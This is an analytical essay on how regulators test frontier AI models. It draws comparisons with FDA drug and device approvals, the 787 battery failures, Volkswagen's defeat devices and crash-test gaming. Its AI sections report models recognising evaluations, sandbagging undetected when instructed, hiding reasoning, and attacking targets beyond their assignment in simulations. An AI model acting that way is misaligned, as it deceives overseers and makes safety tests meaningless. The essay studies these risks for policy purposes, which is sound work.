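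### Can a regulator learn enough from a distance?

In response to the Aduhelm investigation, the FDA told Fortune (2022) that it is "the agency's job to frequently interact with companies" so that it has adequate information for its decisions. The European Commission similarly defends industry's role on JTC 21 on the grounds that the work requires people with detailed technical knowledge. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* goes further, presenting a model in which a regulator's openness to capture leads firms to produce more information.

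This reply is quite persuasive for frontier AI, where the developer's own staff are often the best at eliciting a model's capabilities. A regulator that kept its distance might prescribe a test that any competent engineer at the company could have warned was useless.

Aduhelm and the 737 MAX support the reply less well than one might expect. The FDA employed statisticians who understood the weaknesses in Biogen's data, and the working group continued without them. The FAA had representatives inside Boeing and still misunderstood MCAS. In both cases the regulator had plenty of contact with the company, but unfavourable information didn't reach the people making the decision or didn't change their minds.

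A regulator can work closely with developers and still reduce the risk of capture. The congressional investigators recommended that the FDA record every substantive exchange with a company and adopt rules for joint briefing papers. The FDA's internal review recommended using such papers only when the agency's own staff agree. An AI regulator could also require developers to disclose every test result, including the bad ones. It could give the final decision to people who had no part in designing the test, a separation the European Medicines Agency doesn't make.

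Separate teams are hard to staff because few people outside the developers know how to test a frontier model. Rival companies have the knowledge, but they gain if officials delay a competitor. CAISI, the US government's testing office, may be a better source of independent expertise because its agreements with competing developers let it check one company's claims against what it has seen in the others' models.

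## Which approach copes better with new capabilities and with gaming?

Independent experts can't help a regulator much if their test no longer works by the time they use it. Models may have outgrown the test, or developers may have built their models to do well on it.

### How fast does an AI test age?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The score had doubled about every three months, and one more doubling would take it past 80%.

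Suppose that in October 2025 a regulator had decided to examine any model that scored above 10%, four times the best score at the time. Only an exceptional model would have qualified for examination. Thirteen months later, all four models for which Anthropic gives a score were above 10%, the lowest at 17.9%. The regulator would then have to examine every leading model or choose a new threshold.

A trigger lasts longer if the regulator ties it to a particular harm. A model that can break into a well-defended power company is dangerous even if ten other models can do the same. If many models cross the trigger, the regulator has more models to examine, but it shouldn't raise the trigger for that reason alone.

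Pass marks also go out of date as models improve. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to one set of these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Both results would meet a pass mark of 95%, although failures had become 18 times rarer. OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models did too well on them.

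Some tests of ability also now produce scores at or near the maximum. OpenAI's announcement of the same model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A perfect score shows that a model can do everything in the test, but not how much more it can do.

Even a new test can be too easy. Britain's AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate weakness for an attacker to find, and it was the institute's hardest test of this kind to date. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the institute published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it with their cyber safeguards switched off. The institute can still use Zero Energy to measure how often or how quickly later models succeed, but it will need a harder test to find the limits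 of what they can do.

### How aviation handles a new kind of battery

Aircraft designs can also have features that regulators didn't foresee when they wrote the rules. The FAA then writes "special conditions", which are extra safety requirements for that design, and usually publishes a draft for comment.

Boeing told the FAA in September 2004 that it wanted to use large lithium-ion batteries in its new 787. The battery rules dated from 1965, with additions in the 1970s after nickel-cadmium batteries caught fire. Lithium-ion batteries can fail in other ways. Overcharging one can produce metallic lithium, which may ignite, and some types contain a flammable liquid.

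The FAA published draft conditions in April 2007. The pilots' union, the only commenter, asked for changes to four of them, such as giving the crew a way to put out a battery fire. The FAA replied that the conditions were meant to prevent such fires, and it issued all nine unchanged that autumn. The second condition in the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) required a battery design that ruled out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Others required automatic control of charging and a warning to the crew when a vital battery ran low.

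Special conditions combine prescription and negotiation. The FAA prescribes what the design of a single aircraft model must achieve, and agrees with the manufacturer on how to show that it does. For the 787's batteries, Boeing proposed a test plan and the FAA approved it in January 2007, so the tests were already settled when the pilots' union commented on the requirements three months later.

The tests missed the danger that the conditions had correctly identified. On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a parked 787 in Boston. One of a battery's eight cells had short-circuited, and the heat had spread to other cells. Nine days later, a battery incident on another 787 led to an emergency landing in Japan. According to AINonline's *U.S. Authorities Find 787's Certification Assumptions Unsound* (2013), Boeing had calculated that a failed cell would produce smoke less than once in 10 million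 flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours before the second failure, so the rate was at least 200 times what Boeing expected, although two events are too few for a precise figure.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter from the US board that investigates transport accidents, traces the mistake to an experiment in November 2006. The battery's manufacturer drove a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit. The cell released smoke, but the neighbouring cells only got warmer. Boeing concluded that a short circuit wouldn't spread, so the plan it proposed to the FAA didn't include a short-circuit test.

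The experiment had tested an early version of the battery at an ordinary operating temperature, without the electrical connections it would have on an aircraft. When the NTSB repeated the experiment in 2014 at 70°C, the highest temperature at which the battery was supposed to work, every cell failed.

The FAA had relied mainly on Boeing's expertise to decide which tests were necessary. Yet researchers supporting an Energy Department programme on car batteries had known since about 2000 that a short circuit in one cell could spread to others. The NTSB recommended that the FAA set up a panel of independent experts early in the certification of any new technology.

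It also wanted a standard test for this kind of failure, to replace the separate agreements made for each aircraft's batteries. But a standard test written in 2007 might have been a poor one. When investigators compared three ways of causing a short circuit in a single cell, the peak temperature at the same spot on the case ranged from about 240°C to 375°C. Requiring the mildest method would have extended Boeing's mistake to every aircraft with such a battery.

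The FAA needed about three years after Boeing's announcement to finish the conditions. If an AI regulator took that long, the models it was writing conditions for would no longer be in use. Later conditions can be written faster because officials can reuse earlier ones. In 2016 the FAA issued its first special conditions for non-rechargeable lithium batteries, for a Gulfstream jet. FAA (2017) explained that these batteries had become so common that the agency would issue conditions for other aircraft before manufacturers applied, to avoid costly delays. The agency still used this method in 2026, when it issued its *Special Conditions* for lithium batteries on modified Boeing 757s, this time as a final decision with comments invited afterwards.

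### Cars built for the test

A test can also fail because manufacturers know it too well. Volkswagen sold four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 with software that recognised emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The EPA responded by adding checks designed to find such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

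Volkswagen broke the law, but a manufacturer can also defeat the purpose of a test without cheating. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates cars, introduced a crash test in which a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. The IIHS tested only the driver's side, because a car always has a driver but may not have a passenger. Thirteen manufacturers altered the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating, "good".

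IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings for the driver's side. On the passenger's side, one would have rated good, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the passenger's side of a Toyota RAV4 than into the driver's side, and the door came open.

Engineers couldn't reliably spot the problem by looking. Two of the seven SUVs had visibly different structures on the two sides, but two others that looked symmetrical also protected the passenger much less well.

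The carmakers had done nothing improper. The IIHS had even encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more cars quickly. The test probably saved drivers' lives, but buyers might have assumed that a good rating covered more of the car than it did.

The institute also crashed two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, in an older test that uses 40% of the car's width. Both SUVs did well on the passenger's side. Institute researcher Becky Mueller explained that countries that drive on the left run the older test on the opposite side of the car, so a company selling worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. No other organisation ran the newer test. The institute added a passenger-side version of the newer test in 2017, and five of seven small SUVs rated good in a later round, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small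 Overlap Crash Test*.

### Training a model for the test

An AI developer can raise a model's test score by training it on the test questions or on very similar material. The score then rises faster than the ability or safety the test is supposed to measure. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, which can include published tests and their answers.

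OpenAI used automated attackers to write prompts that might get past GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, and trained the model to resist them. It then drew half the prompts in each of its fixed tests from an attacker that had played no part in the training. Astra refused most of that attacker's prompts. This is better evidence than a test made up entirely of familiar attacks, though OpenAI built both kinds of attacker. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model.

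The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to create one of its new tests. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

An outside tester, AISI, got a less reassuring result. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. All the tests were simulated, with the separate systems that block dangerous activity switched off.

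The two results don't contradict each other, because the scenarios were different. Astra may have learned to respect limits in the kind of situation OpenAI tested but not everywhere, much as a car can protect the driver but not the passenger. A regulator that had accepted OpenAI's test as the standard would have seen a perfect score, though OpenAI acknowledges in its revised card that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

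### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is closer to the Volkswagen case. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A ban on such behaviour, similar to the American ban on "defeat devices" in cars, would be hard to enforce because an inspector may find no instruction to remove or person responsible.

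*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. According to Forkast, by September 2026 the evaluation organisation Apollo Research was finding signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

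OpenAI separately measures "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. A narrower category, "oversight gaming", covers cases where the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful. The distinction matters because a model that notices a test may still behave as it would have anyway.

Both measures depend on what the model writes while it reasons, so they miss anything it doesn't write down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to do badly on tests on purpose, it could do so undetected. This is a serious problem for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score gets a model approved. But the result doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities without being told to.

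In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that evaluations are becoming more misleading, so a new model that only matches its predecessor's alignment scores suggests that alignment has got worse. For example, suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 41% of tests, it will break the rule in about 1.2% of them. If the next version recognises 90%, the figure falls to 0.2%. A regulator with a pass mark of 1% would refuse the first version and approve the second, although both behave equally badly in ordinary use.

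Real models may not behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test, so the effect could be smaller. But a regulator can't correct for the effect without knowing how often a model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

### Secret questions, new questions and outside testers

Keeping the questions secret is the simplest protection against training on them. Google DeepMind keeps most of *Humanity's First Exam* secret, and the US government has classified its benchmark of hacking ability. Secrecy doesn't stop a developer from preparing for a kind of test it expects, or a model from detecting that a question looks artificial. If testers send the questions to a model on the developer's own computers, the developer may also be able to read them, so testers need either a technical barrier or new questions each time.

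New questions also help with ageing, provided they get harder. The monthly refresh in China's chatbot standard does little against gaming, because companies write the new questions themselves. Having the regulator draw them at random from a large secret collection would work better. In the crash test, choosing the side at random on the day would have given carmakers a reason to strengthen both sides.

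When a test changes, its new scores are no longer comparable with the old ones. OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores in its latest card with those in earlier ones, because the questions, policies and grading methods have changed. A regulator can reduce this problem by running the old and new versions once on the same model, which shows how much of a change in score comes from the test. OpenAI did something similar less than three weeks after Astra's release, when it updated some of its alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions to the card.

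Outside testers are valuable mainly because they make different choices from the developer. The AI Security Institute found a weakness in Astra that OpenAI's own scope test hadn't revealed, and foreign crash tests gave carmakers a reason to protect both sides. Several testers with different methods are therefore better than one with an official method. But they don't solve evaluation awareness, since a model may recognise an outsider's test as easily as the developer's.

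The best check on evaluation awareness is probably to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A model should find these tasks harder to tell from real work than an invented scenario, although this was still a simulation. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers let it use tools. A regulator could require the monitoring results and reopen an approval if they were much worse than the tests had predicted. This would come too late to prevent the first harm, and it wouldn't work for an open model that people run on their own computers.

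### Does negotiation help?

Negotiation has an advantage when a product is new. The FAA saw that its rule for older batteries didn't fit the 787's lithium-ion batteries, and it wrote one that did. The old rule would not have required anyone to consider what happens when a lithium-ion battery overcharges. An AI regulator could likewise add a test for an ability that nobody foresaw when writing the general rules.

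But a tailored test is limited by the knowledge of the people who agree on it. Boeing knew the most about the 787's design but misjudged it, and the FAA had no independent expertise to correct the mistake. NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* attributes the fire to both Boeing's design and the FAA's failure to notice the flaw. A regulator that negotiates AI tests should therefore bring in outside experts before it approves the plan, and seek comments on the tests as well as the requirements.

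A developer that negotiates its evaluation also learns exactly what the regulator will measure. This does little harm in a drug trial, because the company can't change the molecule after agreeing on the endpoint, but an AI developer can keep training its model until the test begins. A published prescribed test has the same weakness, and every developer can see it for as long as it remains in force. Negotiation discloses less overall, but it gives the information to the one developer that can use it, when it is most useful.

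Choosing the test questions last can reduce this problem. The regulator and the developer could first agree on the risks to test, the testers' access, the scoring method and the pass mark. The developer would then hand over a final version of the model, and the testers would choose the questions only after that. If the developer trained the model further, the testers would choose new questions. Students sitting an exam similarly know the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions.

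The agreement could also reserve part of the testing for scenarios that the developer doesn't know about. This gives the developer less certainty, and a regulator could abuse it to keep asking for more, as Chinese provincial offices reportedly do. To prevent that, the two sides could settle in advance how large the hidden part will be, which risks it may cover and what result counts as a failure.

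An agreed test should also have an expiry date. The FAA approved Boeing's battery test plan in January 2007 and the aircraft in August 2011, and neither side added the missing short-circuit test in between. A six-month-old test plan for a frontier model may already be out of date. If the plan expired after six months unless the regulator renewed it, someone would at least have to ask whether the test still measured the right thing.

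## What can outsiders see, and are like cases treated alike?

Someone outside the talks, such as a patient, a rival company or a member of Congress, can judge an approval only if enough is public about the standard, the evidence and the regulator's reasons. For the stroke software, the standard might be that it must find 90% of strokes. The evidence would be how many it found, and on whose scans. The reasons might include why the regulator accepted a test at a single hospital. Regulators often publish one of these and withhold the others.

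| | Standard | Evidence | Reasons for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | General guidance is public; agreements with one company usually aren't, at least before approval | FDA reviews, after approval | Public for approvals and, since 2025, for many refusals |
| European medicines | Guidelines are public; advice letters aren't | Assessment reports | Public for approvals and refusals |
| US medical AI devices | General guidance is public; pre-submission feedback isn't | Short summaries that vary in detail | Brief for authorisations, usually nothing for refusals |
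| Chinese chatbots | The national standard is public; officials' own tests aren't | Not public | Not public; officials list only successful filings |
| Developers' frameworks | Public, mostly without pass marks | Developers' own reports, some redacted | Partly public |
| US frontier model reviews | Not public | Only what developers choose to publish | Not public |

The US government used to publish more about frontier models. In June 2026 it reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). A U.S. Senate (2026) letter that month praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. Britain's AI Security Institute still publishes hacking results for OpenAI's models, so it is hard to believe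 that all such reports are too dangerous to release.

### How much does the evidence for drugs vary?

The FDA decides much of what evidence a new drug needs case by case, and the evidence it accepts varies widely. Downing, Aminawung and colleagues (2014), in *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents*, examined 188 drugs that the agency approved for 206 uses between 2005 and 2012. The typical use was supported by two main trials, but 37% had only one. A quarter of the uses rested on trials with 270 patients or fewer in total, and another quarter on trials with 1,550 or more. For 45%, the main trials measured only a stand-in, such as a blood test result, instead of how patients felt or how long they lived.

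A later study by some of the same researchers suggests that the FDA has become more willing to accept a single trial. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) compared three periods and found that the share of newly approved uses supported by at least two main trials fell from 81% in 1995–1997 to 53% in 2015–2017. Over the same years, the share supported only by trials without a comparison group rose from 4% to 17%, although trials also tended to become longer.

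Neither study shows that the FDA treated similar drugs differently. Downing and colleagues found that the evidence varied with the disease, how long patients would take the drug, and whether the disease was rare. Those are all sensible reasons to ask for different trials. For example, a company can't enrol thousands of patients with a disease that only a few hundred people have.

Another way to check consistency is to compare two regulators' decisions on the same drugs. Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications*, looked at 107 applications that went to both the European and American agencies. The agencies agreed on 91% of them at first, and on 98% after companies resubmitted. This is more reassuring about the decisions than about the standards, because two agencies that both accept weak evidence would also agree.

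### When is a difference fair?

A regulator can more easily justify treating applicants differently if it can state the reason as a rule that would apply to anyone, such as "a drug for a fatal disease with no treatment may rely on one trial." The next company with such a drug can invoke that rule, but it can't invoke the good case that another company made at a meeting.

The FDA's terms for the infantile haemangioma trial are consistent with treating like cases alike, because the agency could let other companies make up for a missing second trial in the same way. It also treated Vascepa and its rivals consistently, though slowly. It refused Vascepa's new use in April 2015 but did not withdraw similar approvals from the rival products until April 2016. The FDA's handling of the AMT-130 gene therapy is harder to defend as consistent, because the agency changed its position on the same three-year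 data after its leadership changed.

A regulator could fairly require more of an AI model that anyone can download than of one its developer can switch off. It could also require less of a model that is plainly weaker than those already on sale. But if two closed models have similar hacking abilities and safeguards, the developer's size or relations with the White House shouldn't affect the test.

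### What manufacturers disclose about medical AI

Evidence for AI devices is harder to compare because the public summaries leave out so much. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) read the FDA's summaries for 130 devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the manufacturer reported only retrospective studies, which use data hospitals had already collected. Prospective studies, which follow the software's performance on new patients, are better at revealing problems such as doctors ignoring its warnings. For 93 devices, there was no public evidence of testing at more than one site.

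More recent studies cover more devices:

- Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices, or 43%.
- Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, looked at 903 devices on the FDA's list by August 2024. Summaries for 505 of them (56%) reported a clinical performance study. Another 218 (24%) stated that there had been none. Only 41 of the 505 reported studies were identified as prospective, and 12 as randomised.

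FDA reviewers may have seen a good multi-site study that is missing from the summary because the manufacturer never made it public. The studies that count such evidence also define it differently. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues counted 148 devices with prospective validation, far more than Windecker and colleagues found in a longer list of devices.

Some of the variation in testing is reasonable. Most AI medical devices reach the American market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which doesn't always require a new clinical study. A program that measures the volume of an organ needs less testing than one that tells a doctor whether a patient is having a stroke.

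Different evidence for two programs with the same job is harder to justify. Suppose one stroke program finds 27 strokes out of 30, and another finds 270 out of 300. Both can advertise a detection rate of 90%. But allowing for chance, the first program's true rate could plausibly be from 73% to 98%, while the second's is probably between 86% and 93%. A hospital that sees only the 90% can't tell which program has the better evidence. Requiring every summary to give the number of patients, the number of sites and the type of study would fix this and reveal very little about how the software works.

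### What the FDA's rejection letters add

When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For a long time the public mostly had to rely on the company's account. Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015), who worked at the FDA, compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors*. The press releases matched only 14% of the FDA's statements about the drugs' problems. The agency asked for a new trial in 32 letters, and 13 of those companies didn't mention it publicly.

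In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 such letters for drugs it later approved. In September it added 89 about pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. It removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the letters before publishing them.

Outsiders can see from the letters what happens when the FDA refuses approval despite an agreement with the company. In 2017 the agency agreed, under special protocol assessment, to the design of two trials of MDMA-assisted therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. Both trials met their main endpoint, but the agency refused approval in August 2024 and asked for another trial. Its concerns included how long the benefit lasted and whether the researchers had properly recorded effects such as euphoria, which bear on the risk of abuse.

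This is consistent with the FDA's view that an agreement covers the test and doesn't guarantee approval. But a reader can't tell from the refusal alone whether the company broke its side of the agreement or the FDA criticised something it had earlier accepted. To settle this, the agency would have to publish the agreement alongside the letter. It often releases correspondence with a company after approving a drug, so outsiders can see more about the agreements that led to approval than about those that didn't.

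### The American framework nobody has published

Outsiders can see much less of the framework for testing frontier models under Executive Order 14409. A White House official announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was finished, and said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint*, 2026).

The next day, officials told a handful of companies that the framework would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would know the details. People in the industry worried that other developers wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

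Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out of the discussions. The administration's plan to exempt open models makes this less unfair to open-source developers, since they don't need to prepare for a review that doesn't apply to them. A small company with a closed model has a stronger complaint, because it has to guess at the rules while its larger rivals can design their models and release schedules around them.

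On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. The groups want to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works, but they accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for national security or confidentiality.

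A separate U.S. Senate (2026) letter, from August, argues that customers may choose Chinese models if a black-box process can suddenly cut off access to American ones.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September and asked the court to make the agencies respond quickly, arguing that the information could be out of date within weeks because the government applies the rules afresh to each new model. It wanted the text of the framework, the terms for taking part, the participants' names and the criteria for early access, and said it wasn't seeking the classified benchmark or the threshold at which a model counts as covered.

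The government's first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) showed that almost everything in it was blacked out, except details such as the names of two officials. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month.

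On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It did have to provide an index of them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

| Record | Length | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | 24 May |
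| 28 messages to AI developers about "trusted partners" cleared for early access | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September |

The government cites the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the framework, but the draft is more than two months older than the framework. The messages suggest that officials were clearing particular customers before the framework existed. The day after the earliest message, OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 and the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The index doesn't identify the developer, but it makes it more likely that officials were approving customers, not just being told who they were.

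Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of 6 November. In October, two Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask how much influence the industry had on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

### Are the government's reasons good ones?

The government gave different reasons for different records. It withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, claiming that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage". It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the exemption that protects internal advice and presidential communications.

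The national security exemption covers only classified information, so it may not apply, given what the official said in August. But the official may have been imprecise, or the government may have classified the document later, which it can do under stricter conditions after someone has requested it. The exemption for internal advice probably doesn't cover a finished policy either, since courts generally don't let agencies use it to keep secret the rules they actually apply. The protection for presidential communications is broader and can cover finished documents.

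The case for withholding the partners' names is stronger. The government says it derived them from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted. Publishing the names would help a developer's competitors and show hackers which organisations are worth attacking to get at a powerful unreleased model.

The least convincing claim is that the government can't release any part of the framework. The executive order already makes the outline of the process public. Publishing whom developers should contact or how they can dispute a result seems unlikely to endanger the country.

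The argument for secrecy is stronger in general than as the government applies it here. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* points out that a published framework could tell sophisticated adversaries what officials check and what they miss. An attacker might learn, for example, that the tests cover attacks on power stations but not on water systems. Publishing the tests can also spoil them, because developers can train models on them.

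Critics can find a gap in a test only if they know what the test covers. The pilots' union could comment on the conditions for the 787's batteries because the FAA had published them, but nobody outside could object to the missing short-circuit test. Protect Democracy similarly argues that independent researchers trying to prevent another incident like the Hugging Face break-in can't tell whether the government's review looks for that kind of behaviour. OpenAI and METR each published a detailed account of the break-in within about six weeks, so a developer and its evaluators can evidently explain a serious security failure without waiting years.

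### Publishing part of a standard

The Next Web suggests publishing the review's parameters but not the tests' contents. This would answer most of the complaints. The government could publish, in broad terms, which risks it tests for, and also who makes the decision and by when, what a developer has to hand over, how officials choose early users, and how a company can appeal. It could withhold the test questions, working attack methods, and any weakness it finds in a particular model.

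It is harder to decide whether the threshold should be public. A developer that knows the threshold can aim for a score just below it, perhaps by training its model to do badly on the test. But if the threshold is secret, a developer has to ask to find out whether its model is covered. The government could publish a description, such as "can break into a well-defended company network without human help", and keep the exact score and the tasks secret. Critics could then argue about whether the threshold is in the right place.

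Trade secrets need less protection than companies sometimes suggest. A drug company may not want rivals to read its agreement with the FDA, but American law requires it to register most trials publicly, along with their main endpoints, soon after they begin. An AI developer might reasonably object to publishing its training methods or unreleased products. But once a model is on sale, the developer has less reason to hide the pass mark the model had to reach.

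A regulator can also disclose questions more safely once they are too easy for models and the test no longer uses them. Before the test, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, a short code that anyone can later check against the full document to confirm that the regulator didn't change them after seeing a model's results.

Only someone who can see more than one company's agreement can check whether companies are treated equally. A company that suspects a rival got an easier test can't read the rival's agreement, and probably shouldn't be able to. But an inspector general or a congressional committee could compare the two agreements in private, then publish whether the test, the pass mark or the time allowed differed and what reason officials gave.

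## What does medical AI show about turning agreements into rules?

A regulator can treat companies alike by turning its agreement with the first company into a rule for those that follow. The FDA has a procedure for doing this with medical devices. It used it in 2018 for IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. IDx-DR was the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the images.

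### How IDx and the FDA set up the trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the FDA gave input on the trial's endpoints, statistics and design. IDx, the company that developed the software, paid for the trial. Between January and July 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

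The trial copied the conditions in which doctors would use the software. Staff at ten primary care clinics took the photographs after four hours of training, and none had photographed eyes before. A professional photographer then took more detailed images of the same patients, covering more than twice as much of the retina. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images without knowing the software's answer, and the majority decided the grade.

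IDx could not access the software during the trial. An outside contractor locked it beforehand, handled any maintenance, and kept the results from the company until the data were final.

IDx-DR found about 87% of cases in the clinics, while an almost identical version had found 97% in an earlier laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop to the better comparison images, the inexperienced photographers and a less selected group of patients. If the FDA had accepted the laboratory study, it would have greatly overestimated how well the product worked.

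### What was the pass mark?

The software had to pass on both of the trial's main measures, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% or lower | 77.5% or lower |
| Target | 85% | 82.5% |
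| Result, after statistical adjustment | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Of the 900 participants, 819 had fully analysable results. The software detected more than mild disease in 173 of the 198 who had it, and ruled it out in 556 of the 621 who didn't.

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its sensitivity endpoint of 85%. The estimated sensitivity was above 85%, but its confidence interval goes down to 81.8%, so the trial didn't establish that the true figure is above 85%. The trial's planned statistical test only required it to show that the figure was above 75%. The software would have had to find about 180 of the 198 cases for the whole interval to be above 85%. A pass mark should therefore specify both a number and how sure the regulator wants to be that the product reaches it.

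The distinction also affects how to treat missing data. The reading centre couldn't grade 40 participants. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the target, but the interval would still have been above 75%. Another 33 people had photographs too poor for the software to analyse, and ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower the sensitivity to 83%. But leaving them out was reasonable because the product's instructions tell clinics to retest such patients or refer them to a specialist.

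The FDA accepted a test that misses one case in eight partly because the disease progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch what the first one missed. The software also flagged everyone whose retinopathy was beyond a certain severity. The alternative was often worse. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists doing an ordinary eye examination found 33% to 73% of cases, and fewer than half of people with diabetes have the examinations doctors recommend.

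### What the first device leaves behind

IDx applied for authorisation on 12 January 2018 and received it on 11 April. It used the De Novo route, which is for devices with low or moderate risk and no equivalent already on the market. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a legal category for the device and writes "special controls", requirements that every later device in the category must meet. The maker of a later device can then use an easier route, 510(k), by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

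The FDA named IDx-DR's category "retinal diagnostic software device". According to the agency's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the maker of any such device must:

- measure its sensitivity and specificity, and how often its positive and negative results are right, under the conditions in which people will use it
- give a confidence interval for each measure
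- find out how much the results vary with the user and the camera
- train users, and test whether the training works
- write a protocol that defines how large a change to the software could affect its safety or effectiveness
- summarise the trial on the label, including who the patients were and where it took place.

The list includes no performance targets like the 85% and 82.5% in IDx's trial. The FDA turned the trial's method into a rule but left the targets to be settled for each product.

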